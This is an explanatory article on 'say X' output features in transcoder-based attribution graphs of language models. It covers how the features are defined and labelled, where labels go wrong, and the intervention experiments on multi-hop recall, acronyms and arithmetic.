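# "Say X" Output Features in Attribution Graphs of Language Models

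## What a "say X" feature is and where it sits in an attribution graph

A "say X" feature is a unit of computation inside a language model whose main effect is to make one word, or one family of words, more likely to come next. For example, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) mapped the steps behind that answer in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, and one of the last nodes before the output was a group of features they labelled "say Austin". The label is shorthand for the features' effect on the score the model gives "Austin" as the next word.

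### From text to scores

A language model reads and produces text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each token enters the network as a vector (a list of numbers), and the network keeps one running vector for every position in the text. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives the usual description, in which every layer computes something from the running vector and adds the result back to it. At any depth, the vector is therefore the sum of the original token's vector and everything the layers have added so far. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. The components that add to it are attention heads, which carry information from one position to another, and MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons), which work on each position separately.

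After the last layer the model rescales the residual stream, a step called normalization, and compares it with a table that holds one "unembedding" vector for each token in the vocabulary. The dot product of the two vectors is that token's logit, its raw score. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. It follows that the odds of one token over another depend only on the gap between their logits:

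$$\frac{P(\text{A})}{P(\text{B})} = e^{\,z_A - z_B}$$

Adding 1 to a single token's logit multiplies its odds relative to every other token by $e$, about 2.7, regardless of the other tokens' logits.

Everything in the residual stream is a sum, so the contribution of each MLP neuron can be listed separately, but most neurons make poor units for explaining an answer. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, such as cat heads, the fronts of cars and paws. In the paper's blinded tests on language models of standard design, people looking at a neuron could quickly form a clear hypothesis about what activated it in only 35% of cases. The favoured explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over many neurons.

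### What a transcoder replaces

A transcoder can help avoid this problem. It is a second, much wider network that researchers train to reproduce an MLP's output from the same input. Training also penalizes activity, so nearly all of the transcoder's units stay at zero on any given token. These units are the features. Each has an encoder vector, which determines how active the feature is on a given input, and a decoder vector, which the transcoder multiplies by that activity and adds to its output. Because few features are active at once, each is more likely to correspond to something a person can name.

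Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, the methods paper that accompanied the Dallas study, used a cross-layer version. Its features take their input at one layer and contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. If $\mathbf{x}^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the activities of the features at that layer are

$$\mathbf{a}^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\left(W_{enc}^{\ell}\,\mathbf{x}^{\ell}\right)$$

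where JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero and leaves the others alone. The transcoder's estimate of the MLP output at layer $\ell$ then adds up the contributions of all features at that layer and before it:

$$\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,\mathbf{a}^{\ell'}$$

A feature at layer 10 of an 18-layer model therefore has nine decoder vectors, one for each layer from 10 to 18.

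The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token. For an 18-layer research model the figures were 10 million and 88. The imitation is far from perfect. The normalized reconstruction error was 21.7% for Haiku and about 11.5% for the smaller model, and when Ameisen and colleagues put the transcoder in place of all the smaller model's MLPs, the most likely next token stayed the same on only half of the test prompts. (They had left out the prompts on which the model was more than 80% confident, so the test was not an easy one.)

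The cross-layer design can also shorten paths in the attribution graph. In many models, each layer re-amplifies information that earlier layers added, and a per-layer transcoder, which handles one layer at a time, shows this as a chain of near-duplicate features. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer version produced a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version collapsed into features at layer 1. The collapsed path is easier to read, but the real network may well go through the steps it leaves out. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) used the simpler per-layer transcoders, with 163,840 features at each layer, to study the open Qwen-3 models.

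### Building the graph

A substitute that matches the model's output half the time is a weak basis for explaining a particular answer. So for each prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a corrected copy called the local replacement model. At every layer and position, they add back the difference between the MLP's output and the transcoder's. These corrections appear in the graph as error nodes, which have outputs but no inputs and which nobody can interpret. The researchers also fix the attention patterns (how much each position draws on each other position) and the normalization denominators at their values from the original model's run on the prompt. The copy then gives exactly the model's output on that prompt, and its only remaining nonlinear step is each feature's threshold.

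That makes it possible to say precisely how much one node contributes to another. For a source feature $s$ and a target $t$, the weight of the edge between them is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activity and $w_{s \to t}$ is a fixed linear weight, the sum over every route from the source's decoder vectors to the target's encoder vector that passes through no other feature. In the simplest case, where both features sit at the same position and no attention head comes between them, $w_{s \to t}$ is just a dot product of decoder and encoder. Dunefsky and colleagues point out that this dot product is the same for every prompt, so only the activity varies. Routes through attention heads do depend on the prompt, since the attention patterns do. All the edges into a feature add up to its input before the threshold, with nothing left over.

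The resulting attribution graph has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the active features, the errors and the most likely output tokens. It does not show why attention drew on one position rather than another, because the method takes attention patterns as given.

A raw graph can have millions of edges, so an algorithm prunes it, keeping the nodes and edges that most influence the output. The default settings remove about nine in ten nodes and reduce the behaviour explained by about 20%. Researchers then manually group features that play the same role on the prompt into supernodes, such as "Say Austin". In one graph, *Circuit Tracing* groups three features that respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts, because only the word's initial D matters on that prompt.

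Even a copy that matches the model's output exactly may use a different mechanism. To check, researchers inhibit a supernode in the real model, typically by setting its features to a negative multiple of their normal activity, and record what happens to other features and to the output. Ameisen and colleagues note that with attention held fixed, a direct edge between two features will almost always pass this test, because the experiment repeats the same linear arithmetic that produced the edge. Effects further downstream are more informative, especially the effect on the model's next word.

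### Input, abstract and output features

*Circuit Tracing* uses the label "say X" for output features, which "promote a specific token X" or a category of closely related tokens. The paper adds that these features are common in late layers, but an output feature is defined by its effect on the next token, not by its depth.

Input features are common in early layers and are most naturally described by the text that activates them, such as the word "digital". More abstract features lie between input and output features and take more work to label. A researcher may have to look at the contexts in which the feature is active, the tokens it promotes and the features it connects to. Lindsey and colleagues report that the paths in most of their graphs run from features about the prompt's tokens, through features about concepts, to output features, which they find easiest to understand by the tokens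 those features promote or suppress.

Input and output features for the same word differ partly in when they are active. An input feature for "digital" is active once the word has appeared, while a "say digital" feature is active at the position just before the word would appear, whether or not it does.

A "say X" feature can favour a single answer, like "say Austin", or a class of answers, like "say a capital". The graph for a made-up acronym shows several levels of breadth. Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the 18-layer model continues with the single token "DAG". Its graph contains features for saying something with A in the middle ("say _A"), something that begins with DA, and DAG itself, all at layer 13 or later. The narrower features get part of their input from the broader ones, much as "say a capital" feeds "say Austin" in the Dallas graph.

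### How much a feature raises a word's score

The edge from a "say X" feature to an output token has a simple form, and it follows from what has gone before. Suppose feature $s$ is active at the last position of the prompt, with activity $a_s$. At each layer from its own onward it adds $a_s$ times the decoder vector for that layer to the residual stream. The stream is a sum, so by the end the feature has added $a_s \mathbf{d}_s$, where $\mathbf{d}_s$ is the sum of its decoder vectors:

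$$\mathbf{d}_s = \sum_{\ell \ge \ell_s} W_{dec,\,s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}$$

Normalization would normally spoil this, because it divides the stream by a quantity that depends on everything in it, this feature included. With the denominator frozen, it is division by a constant, and one can absorb the constant into the unembedding vectors. The feature's direct contribution to the logit of token $v$, whose unembedding vector is $\mathbf{u}_v$, is then

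$$\Delta z_v = a_s\,(\mathbf{d}_s \cdot \mathbf{u}_v)$$

For a per-layer transcoder the sum has only one term.

In an invented example, a "say Austin" feature has activity 4, and the dot product of its summed decoder vectors with the unembedding vector is 0.5 for "Austin" and 0.1 for "Dallas". The feature adds 4 × 0.5 = 2.0 to the logit of "Austin" and 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 to that of "Dallas". This raises the "Austin" logit by 1.6 relative to the "Dallas" logit, which multiplies the odds of "Austin" over "Dallas" by $e^{1.6}$, or about 5. "Dallas" could still be the more likely output. If the rest of the network made it ten times as likely as "Austin", it would remain about twice as likely with the feature included.

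The same arithmetic applies to inhibition experiments. Setting the feature's activity to zero removes the factor of five. Setting it to −4, the opposite of its normal value, lowers the gap by 3.2 and cuts the odds to about a twenty-fifth of what they were, assuming that nothing else in the network responds.

A model would need both broad and narrow features. A "say a capital" feature that adds 1.8 to the logit of every state capital, and nothing to other words, would make each capital about six times as likely relative to words that aren't capitals. But it wouldn't make "Austin" more likely relative to "Sacramento", so the model would need something else to choose between them. Hanna and Ameisen suspect a similar split in Qwen-3, where much of the influence on a choice between "a" and "an" probably comes from features that raise the logits of both.

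Hanna and Ameisen subtract the average unembedding vector from $\mathbf{u}_v$ before taking the dot product. This removes the part of a feature's effect that adds the same amount to every logit, which doesn't change any probability. In the example, both contributions would shift equally and the gap would still be 1.6. The formula also leaves out attention. A direct effect passes through no other feature, but it may still pass through attention heads. For a feature at the last position, attention adds a second term. A feature on an earlier word, such as "Dallas", can affect the output directly only through attention, because the residual stream doesn't carry information between positions.

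### Earlier work on neurons

The idea that late layers turn concepts back into words predates the "say X" label. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues studied models they had modified to make neurons easier to interpret. They found that early neurons often helped assemble raw tokens into meanings, middle neurons were more abstract, and late neurons were involved in mapping concepts back to tokens. Lindsey and colleagues call the last stage "retokenization" and describe their own graphs as broadly consistent with it.

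Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) made the link to the vocabulary explicit in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*. They treated the output of each MLP as an update to the model's running prediction and split it into smaller updates, one for each parameter vector in the layer. Many of these smaller updates promoted a set of words with a recognisable theme. By intervening on the updates, they cut the toxicity of GPT-2's text by almost half.

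The closest forerunner of the "say X" feature is the "prediction neuron", described by Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*. They multiplied each neuron's output weights by the unembedding matrix, which is the dot product above with a neuron in place of a feature, and examined how the effects were distributed over the vocabulary. A prediction neuron raises a coherent set of tokens, such as the years from 1700 to 2050, and leaves most others roughly unchanged. A suppression neuron lowers such a set instead. In five GPT-2 models trained from different random starting points, prediction neurons became increasingly common from about halfway through the layers until the very end, where suppression neurons were more common. Five Pythia models showed largely the same pattern. Gurnee and colleagues concluded that late MLPs build a prediction by suppressing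 words as well as promoting them, so Geva's account was incomplete. They compared neurons of this type to an animal's motor neurons.

They also found a neuron whose influence the direct-effect formula can miss. It is in the final layer of GPT-2 medium and has unusually large output weights, but the dot-product measure gives it almost no effect on any logit. When they artificially increased its activation, the normalization denominator rose sharply. This moved all the logits closer together, which made the model's prediction less certain while hardly changing the order of the candidates. An analysis that freezes the denominator would give this neuron a direct effect close to zero.

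By 2024 researchers knew that late layers contain units best described by the words they promote, and could find them from the weights alone. But the weights don't show what made a unit active on a particular prompt. Dunefsky and colleagues had begun to trace transcoder features back to their causes in small models, and the two Anthropic papers of 2025 extended this method to a production model, using error nodes to mark what the features leave unexplained. The path back from "say Austin" runs through features for Texas and for saying a capital to the words "Dallas" and "capital" in the prompt.

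## How a feature comes to be labelled "say X", and when the label is wrong

Training a transcoder produces only vectors and activities, so someone has to look at a feature and give it a name such as "Texas" or "say Austin". Ameisen and colleagues did this by hand. They sometimes started from a language model's suggestion, but generally found people's labels more reliable.

### Promoted tokens and surrounding texts

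The two main kinds of evidence for a "say X" label are the tokens that the feature most strongly promotes and suppresses through its direct effect on the logits, and the texts on which the feature is active. A "say Austin" feature should have "Austin" near the top of the tokens it promotes, and should be active on whatever word comes just before "Austin", such as "in" or "is".

The promoted tokens tend to be more informative for features in later layers. Texts that activate the feature are available for every feature, but they are indirect evidence. They can show that "Austin" tends to come next when the feature is active, but not that the feature makes "Austin" more likely.

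Lindsey and colleagues found late features in Claude 3.5 Haiku for which the two kinds of evidence conflict. One is typically active just before "Austin", so someone looking only at the texts would label it "say Austin", but it strongly lowers that token's score. A similar feature for "rabbit" lowers "rabbit" while raising the fragments "ra" and "bit". Lindsey and colleagues suspect that such features regulate the model's confidence in a word that is already likely. They are unsure of the exact role, and don't know why the features are so common or why they are prominent only in late layers. The suppression neurons that Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues found at the very end of GPT-2 may be related.

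Sometimes the promoted tokens don't help with labelling. *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025) describes an automatic labelling method for Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features and attribution graphs. The site's previous method mostly used the tokens on which a feature was most active, so it usually missed "say X" features. The new method also gives the labelling model the feature's top promoted tokens and the tokens that came right after each peak in activity.

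Lin's main example is a feature at layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google with 26 layers. The old method had labelled it "citation numbers". The new method labelled it "say 8", because the token after the feature's peak activation was "8" in every sampled text. But the tokens it promotes most have nothing to do with 8. The feature may raise "8" indirectly, through features in later layers, or it may only detect places where an 8 is likely to come next. Another of Lin's examples, at layer 21, promotes the names of cities, but the method labelled it "cities", without the "say". If a "say X" feature is one that promotes X, it seems the second label should include "say" and the first should not. Neuronpedia shows labels from this method by default in its graphs for layers 16 to 25 of Gemma-2-2B, so "say" in those graphs doesn't mean that anyone has checked the feature's effect.

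### When both kinds of evidence agree

A label can be wrong even if the promoted tokens and the texts agree. Ameisen and colleagues found this while studying how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers. Using texts alone, they took one feature to mean "the sum ends in 5" because of what came after the places where it was active. Since addition can be tested on every case, they then ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The feature responded only to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, so they renamed it "_6 + _9".

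The original label was right that the feature directly raises answers ending in 5, but wrong about which inputs activate it. A "sum ends in 5" feature would also be active for 7 + 8, and this one isn't.

There is a mathematical reason for the model to have both kinds of feature. Suppose a feature reads the two final digits, $a$ and $b$, straight from the features for the two numbers. Its input before the threshold is then a sum of separate contributions, $h(a,b) = f(a) + g(b) + c$, and it follows that

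$$h(6,9) + h(7,8) = h(6,8) + h(7,9)$$

If both terms on the left are above the feature's threshold, at least one term on the right must be too. So a feature that is active for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8 must also be active for 6 + 8 or 7 + 9, whose sums end in 4 and 6. A single feature therefore can't detect "ends in 5" in one step. The model needs an intermediate layer of features such as "_6 + _9" and "_7 + _8", which feed a more general "say a number ending in 5" feature. If a researcher gives all of these features the same label, the labels hide the step in which the model does the sum.

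Researchers can list every possible input for two-digit sums, but not for most words. Ameisen and colleagues made numerous labelling mistakes even with the sums, and they expect the problem to be much worse for something like the many gradations of refusal.

### One label, many features

To test whether "say during" names one thing inside the model, Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them. Every feature they found was active on only some of the prompts, and the features seemed less general in larger transcoders.

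This is an example of feature splitting, in which a transcoder learns several narrow features where a person would expect one broad one. A transcoder with more features can use different ones for different contexts that lead to the same word. A related problem is feature absorption, in which a narrow feature takes over cases that belong to a general one. This can produce a feature such as "U.S. cities except for New York and Los Angeles".

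The twelve-prompt test is evidence about the transcoder's features, and the model itself may be more unified. Any feature that directly promotes "during" must write to the residual stream in a direction that aligns with the unembedding vector for "during". So these features share an effect, even if different inputs trigger them.

Researchers deal with splitting by grouping such features into one supernode. Ameisen and colleagues generally want the members of a supernode to promote each other and to push later nodes in the same direction. They tried clustering features automatically, by decoder vectors or graph connections, but no method produced all the groupings they needed. Manual grouping is slow and probably loses information. It also makes it hard to tell whether a mechanism carries over from one prompt to another, because a different subset of the "say during" features may be active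 each time. A smaller transcoder would split features less but also capture less of what the model does.

### A rule based on where a feature is active

Reading one graph can take an experienced researcher about two hours, so several groups have tried to automate the labelling. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, label features with fixed rules. For each graph, a language model writes four or five short "probe" prompts about the same concepts as the original prompt. The researchers measure each feature's activity on every word of the probes, then use the rules to sort the features into four roles, one of which is Say-X.

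A Say-X feature peaks in activity on function words, such as "is" or "the". Its highest activity on a function word must exceed its highest activity on a content word by at least half of its overall maximum, and the confidence that its peaks belong on function words must be at least 0.9. The program then looks for a content word up to seven tokens away, searching forward from "is" and backward from "of", and names the feature after that word. The paper's main text places Say-X features in the later half of the network, but the appendix sets the cut-off at layer 7 of 26, and one of the examples, Say (founder), is at layer 11.

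The rule uses where a feature is active, not its logit effects, as evidence that the feature promotes a word. That kind of inference would fail for the feature that lowers "Austin".

Birardi and Paulo's main example is a layer-20 feature called Say (capital). On the original Dallas prompt it is weakly active (3.6) on the final "is", and on that evidence alone it could be a detector for the word "is". On a probe that ends "for a state is the capital city", it reaches about 63 on the "the" just before "capital", which fits the label. But on the probe "The capital city of Texas is Austin", it reaches 26 on "is", where the next word is "Austin". The feature may promote the word "capital", the names of capitals, or both, and its list of promoted tokens would help settle which.

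A bigger reason to doubt the labels is that fifteen features that the rules named Say (Austin) in the Dallas graph became Say (Sacramento) in the Oakland graph. Birardi and Paulo consider this change appropriate because the features point to the new answer. However, a feature's decoder vectors are the same on every prompt, so apart from any effect through attention heads, a feature that favours "Austin" over "Sacramento" on one prompt must favour it on every prompt. These fifteen features more likely promote capitals in general, or respond to the position where an answer is due, and the rules name them after whichever answer comes next.

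### What the swap experiments test

Birardi and Paulo also tested their groups by intervening on the model. They tried to change its answer from one state's capital to another's by suppressing the feature groups for the first state and amplifying those for the second, then checked whether the new capital appeared in the model's next few words. As controls, they used random features matched for number and layer, and the most influential features in the graph, up to the same total influence.

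| Question | Pairs | Labelled groups | Random features | Influence-matched features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Author of the book with a character | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founder of the company behind a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| First name of a painting's painter | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The labelled groups clearly capture something about US capitals and books. They do worse on products, and on paintings their advantage over influence-matched features could be chance. That control covered only 56 of the 90 pairs. One likely reason for the weak result on paintings is that a first name such as "Claude" has many associations unrelated to painting.

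The 72.8% figure is also a best case. For each pair, Birardi and Paulo tried seven combinations of the city, state and capital features, searched for a better strength if the default failed, and kept the best result. With all three kinds of feature at the default strength, the success rate was about 31%. For the random control, they searched for a better strength in a similar way, but chose among three random sets instead of seven combinations.

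The labels may be useful mainly for choosing which features to leave out. At the default strength, swapping only the state and capital features worked for 44% of pairs, better than swapping the city features as well. In a smaller experiment with Austin as the target, using the 200 most influential features as a single set worked for 2% of the other states. An earlier version, in which the search could choose subsets of those features by label, worked for 82%.

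None of this isolates the Say-X groups. The swaps change all the features related to a concept, so the "capital" part of a swap to Texas can include features for Austin itself as well as the Say (Austin) features. The 72.8% is evidence that the groups are about the right concepts, but it doesn't establish whether any of them should be labelled "Say".

The random control interventions removed the original answer in 83% of US pairs, and the labelled ones did so in 93%. So if a researcher inhibits some features and "Austin" disappears, this is weak evidence that they were "say Austin" features. Making a specific new answer appear is stronger evidence, because it is much less likely to happen by accident.

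### Asking a language model for the label

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, use OpenAI's GPT-5 mini to write a short label for each feature. The model receives five texts on which the feature is active, along with the tokens the feature most promotes and suppresses. In a later step, it groups the labelled features into supernodes.

The instructions treat "say X" as a stronger claim than "X" and call for consistent evidence, for example that X repeatedly comes right after the word on which the feature is active. In unclear cases the model should use plain "X". The texts are the primary evidence, and promoted tokens count only if they show a clear pattern. Groups for "say X", "X" and "suppress X" must stay separate, so there is at least a place for features like the one that suppresses "Austin". The instructions also forbid "say" groups for function words,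 which keeps graphs about capitals tidy but would leave the "during" features without a group.

One sample label shows why promoted tokens matter. The feature is active on state names and in passages about state officials, and its top promoted tokens are all forms of "governor" or "govern". GPT-5 mini labelled it "say governor". Birardi and Paulo's rule probably wouldn't identify it as a "say X" feature, because its activity isn't concentrated on function words.

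Patel and colleagues' main result is that, for 97 of 100 two-step questions like the one about Dallas, the method produced a supernode for the intermediate step, the state or country that the prompt doesn't name. The researchers matched supernode names by their text, so a group called "say Texas" would count just as much as one called "Texas". The result shows that the method rarely misses the intermediate concept, but it doesn't test whether "say" labels are correct.

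They also measured how coherent the supernodes were. Given a description of a supernode and ten feature descriptions, a language model had to pick the one that belonged. It succeeded 81% of the time when the method grouped each graph's top 50 features, compared with 67% for groups made by people. This test measures whether labels are consistent with each other, and consistent labels can still be wrong about what the features do. On arithmetic prompts, Patel and colleagues found their labels too coarse to capture the known structure, so the method would not have caught the "_6 + _9" mistake.

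### Scoring features by what they do

A more direct approach is to increase a feature's activation and see what the model outputs. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) did this in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* with sparse autoencoders, which are closely related to transcoders. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs the residual stream at one layer, so its features represent what is in the stream at that point, regardless of which component put it there.

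For each feature, Arad and colleagues listed the 20 tokens that its decoder vector most promotes. The input score is the share of the feature's top activating tokens that are on this list. For the output score, they ran the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and raised the feature's activity by a large amount. They then took the highest-ranked token from the list, with rank $r$ and probability $p$ in a vocabulary of size $|V|$, and computed

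$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p, \qquad S_{out} = P_{\text{after}} - P_{\text{before}}$$

If the intervention makes a listed token the model's first choice with a probability of 80%, and that token was very unlikely before, the output score is about 0.8.

They sampled 100 features from each layer of Gemma-2-2B and the larger Gemma-2-9B. In the first half of the network, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, this pattern was reversed, and in the layers between, both scores were low. Few features scored highly on both.

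For example, a layer-8 feature for "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. When the researchers turned it up far enough, the model repeated "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A layer-22 feature for "hair" had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81, and a moderate increase produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair. Both features have clear lists of promoted tokens, but only the "hair" feature makes the model say the tokens on its list. So a list of promoted tokens isn't enough to justify a "say" label either, at least in early layers, where later computation can change the effect.

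Arad and colleagues then used the output score to choose features for steering. Without selection, continuations of up to 20 tokens contained an average of 0.5 to 0.6 tokens from the feature's list. Keeping only features with output scores of at least 0.9 raised the average to between 1.1 and 1.4, while keeping all features from the later layers raised it only to about 0.8. Some improvement from using the output score was likely because the measure of success uses the same list of tokens.

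AxBench, a benchmark that other researchers built to compare steering methods, is a more independent test. It scores whether the text includes the intended concept, reads fluently and follows the instruction. Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement over the scores AxBench had published for sparse autoencoders, but their own run without selection already scored higher than those. Compared with that run, selection raised the score from 0.293 to 0.546 (about 86%) at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, and from 0.387 to 0.470 (about 21%) at layer 31. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 1.07.

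These experiments steer one feature at a time, so they may understate what steering can achieve if several features have the same function. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that selecting the features whose activity correlates best with a behaviour is not the best way to steer a model, and suggests that including split features can improve the selection.

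## "Say X" features in multi-hop recall and other one-token answers

To complete "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a person needs to know that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. Researchers call combining facts in this way multi-hop recall. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers in a single token, without writing down any steps, so it may have memorized a similar sentence from its training data instead of combining the two facts. Lindsey and colleagues used the attribution graph to find out whether the model identifies Texas as an intermediate step.

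### Two routes to "Austin"

One route in the graph starts at the word "capital", which activates features for the idea of a capital city, including one that responds to it in several languages. These features activate "say a capital". The other route starts at "Dallas", whose features activate a group of "Texas" features, with some contribution from the word "state". The "Texas" features respond to various things connected with the state, and none is specific to Dallas or Austin. Both routes lead to "say Austin", which raises the logit of "Austin".

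Some edges skip steps. "Texas" and "say a capital" both raise "Austin" directly as well as through "say Austin", and "Dallas" has a direct edge to "say Austin" that bypasses "Texas". Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model does reason in two steps here, but also uses a shortcut in parallel.

The groups are looser than their names suggest. One "say Austin" feature is active on landmarks in central Texas, but it belongs in the group because "Austin" is the token it promotes most. The "say a capital" group is more mixed. One member promotes the capitals of US states. Another mostly promotes national capitals, although it is most active on lists of US states and their capitals. A third is often active just before the name of a capital, but the tokens it promotes most look unrelated to capitals. The evidence for including it is weaker, because only the surrounding texts and its place in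 the graph support the label.

### Inhibiting and swapping groups

On the original prompt, the model gives "Austin" a probability of 98%. Lindsey and colleagues inhibited one group of features at a time by setting each feature to −2 times its normal activity. They had fixed the labels and groups beforehand, so they couldn't adjust them to fit the results.

Inhibiting "Dallas" reduced "Texas" and "say Austin" to zero but left "say a capital" at 88% or more of its normal activity. The model still named a state capital, but the wrong one, with Albany at 34% and Sacramento at 33%. Inhibiting "capital" lowered "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left "Texas" mostly intact, and the most likely completion became "Texas". Inhibiting "say a capital" also led to completions that weren't capitals.

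A swap is a harder test. Lindsey and colleagues built a second graph for the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and took the "California" features from it. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, inhibited "Texas" and switched on "California". The prompt still contained the word "Dallas", but the model answered "Sacramento" with a probability of 97%. They made four more swaps of the same kind:

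| Features put in place of "Texas" | Strength | New answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 2 | Sacramento | 97% |
| Georgia | 2 | Atlanta | 78% |
| British Columbia | 8 | Victoria | 92% |
| China | 8 | Beijing | 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | 8 | Constantinople | 93% |

The three places that aren't US states needed a much stronger intervention. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the features for these places fit less naturally into the circuit for this prompt.

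The swaps are good evidence that the model can use a "Texas" step to find the answer, and Birardi and Paulo's swaps in Gemma-2-2B support this. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) reports that early features often carry over when the city in the prompt changes, while "say X" features come later and specialize in promoting outputs. But the swaps don't show how much of the original answer came through "Texas" and how much through the shortcut, because they push "Texas" below zero.

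### Why some of these results are nearly automatic

Changing a cross-layer feature is complicated because it writes to many layers. Suppose a feature at layer 1 writes to layers 2 and 3. In the real network, part of what happens at layer 3 may result from what happened at layer 2. If a researcher changes the feature's contribution at layer 2, lets the network respond, and then also changes its contribution at layer 3, the researcher counts some of the feature's effect twice. Over many layers, this error could become large.

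Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with constrained patching. They choose a range of layers and add the change due to the feature's new activity to the original output of each MLP in that range. They calculate these sums once, at the start, and hold the MLPs to them. The network computes normally only after the range. Attention patterns stay fixed throughout.

Within the range, the MLPs can't react to the intervention. If a researcher multiplies the activity of feature $s$ by $M$, and the range covers all the layers that feed into a target feature $t$, the target's input changes by

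$$\Delta h_t = (M-1)\,A_{s \to t}$$

where $A_{s \to t}$ is the edge weight from the graph. Apart from the constant, this is the graph's own number, which is why direct edges almost always pass.

In layers after the range, the MLPs recompute their outputs and the graph's predictions can fail. Lindsey and colleagues explain that mechanisms missing from the graph may overwhelm a direct effect, or that a chain of several features may exist in the graph but not in the real model.

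Inhibiting "Dallas" lowers "Texas", but this is weak evidence for the circuit. The drop in "say Austin" is only somewhat stronger evidence, because "Dallas" also has a direct edge to that group. The change in the model's output from "Austin" to other state capitals is much more informative because, as Lindsey and colleagues point out, outputs are easy to interpret and don't depend on how the transcoder divides up the computation.

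The formula also shows how strong these interventions are. Suppose "Texas" normally adds 2 to the input of a "say Austin" feature. Setting "Texas" to zero ($M = 0$) removes that 2. Setting it to −2 times its normal activity ($M = -2$) lowers the input by 6, three times its normal contribution.

Ameisen and colleagues often had to set features to negative values to change the model's answer, and they often had to set newly activated features well above their typical activity. They suspect that their interventions capture only part of a mechanism, even when the graph describes it correctly. Constrained patching is probably one cause. Patching every layer would apply a feature's whole effect but leave the network no chance to respond, so researchers have to patch fewer layers. The group may also be missing other features with the same role.

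The researchers typically tried several ranges and used the one with the largest effect. A successful inhibition shows that a group of features can move the answer in the predicted direction, but because of this selection, it probably overstates how much the group matters on an ordinary run.

Ameisen and colleagues also tested the method on 20 prompts. They set features to zero one at a time and compared the effects on later features with the influence that the graphs predicted. The rank correlation was 0.72, which is fairly high. They then disturbed the local replacement model and the real model in the same way. One layer later, the two had changed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the gap grew considerably over further layers. This is a particular concern for "say X" features, which often come at the end of long chains.

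### The same arrangement in other circuits

Other graphs also combine a feature for the class of answer with features for the particular answer. Given "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the 18-layer model predicts "basketball" with 65% probability. The words "plays" and "sport" activate a "say a sport" feature, which raises the logits for "basketball", "football" and other sports. The name activates features related to basketball, which raise the logit for "basketball" and lower the one for "football". Inhibiting either the "sport" or the "Michael Jordan" features strongly affected the "basketball" logit but affected the other group of features much less, which is consistent with the two routes running in parallel.

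In the acronym graph for "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", "Digital" activates features for a D at the start, "Analytics" for an A in the middle and "Group" for a G at the end. Attention heads carry this information to the last position, where the letter features feed "say DA_" and "say DAG". When Ameisen and colleagues inhibited a word, the features for its letter became less active. Inhibiting either "Digital" or "Analytics" also made "say DA_" less active, since it depends on both letters.

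Inhibiting "say _A" at a strength of −1 barely changed the score of "DAG", while a strength of −5 had a visible effect. By the formula above, the push at −5 is three times as large as at −1. The "say _A" group contains only one feature, compared with six in the group for D, and that feature acts on the output mainly through "say DA_". The small effect at −1 could therefore come from a weaker combined output of the features that Ameisen and colleagues happened to find for the middle letter, so it doesn't show that the letter has no role in the model's computation.

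"Analytics" affects the answer mostly through "say" features at layer 13 and later. If the intervention's layer range extends past those features, they can't respond, so inhibiting "Analytics" appears to have less effect than it really does.

Arithmetic raises a different problem, because a model sometimes has to compute a number without saying it. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completes "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with "27". A feature for "4 + 5" pushes directly towards "9", which would be the right answer to a simple sum. It also activates features that use 9 as an input to the multiplication, and these lead to "3 × 9" and "say 27". Features that recognise a sum about to be multiplied help activate both calculations. (The "_6 + _9" feature also does much of its work through later features: on a journal citation, inhibiting it had little direct effect on the output but still changed the predicted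 year.)

It is less clear what stops the model from answering "9". One feature in the graph seems to mean "9, as an intermediate step", and it suppresses "9" more than any other token. It could therefore counteract the push towards "9", but its effect in this graph is weak. The strongest inputs against "9" come from error nodes, so Lindsey and colleagues leave open whether this feature matters in the real model.

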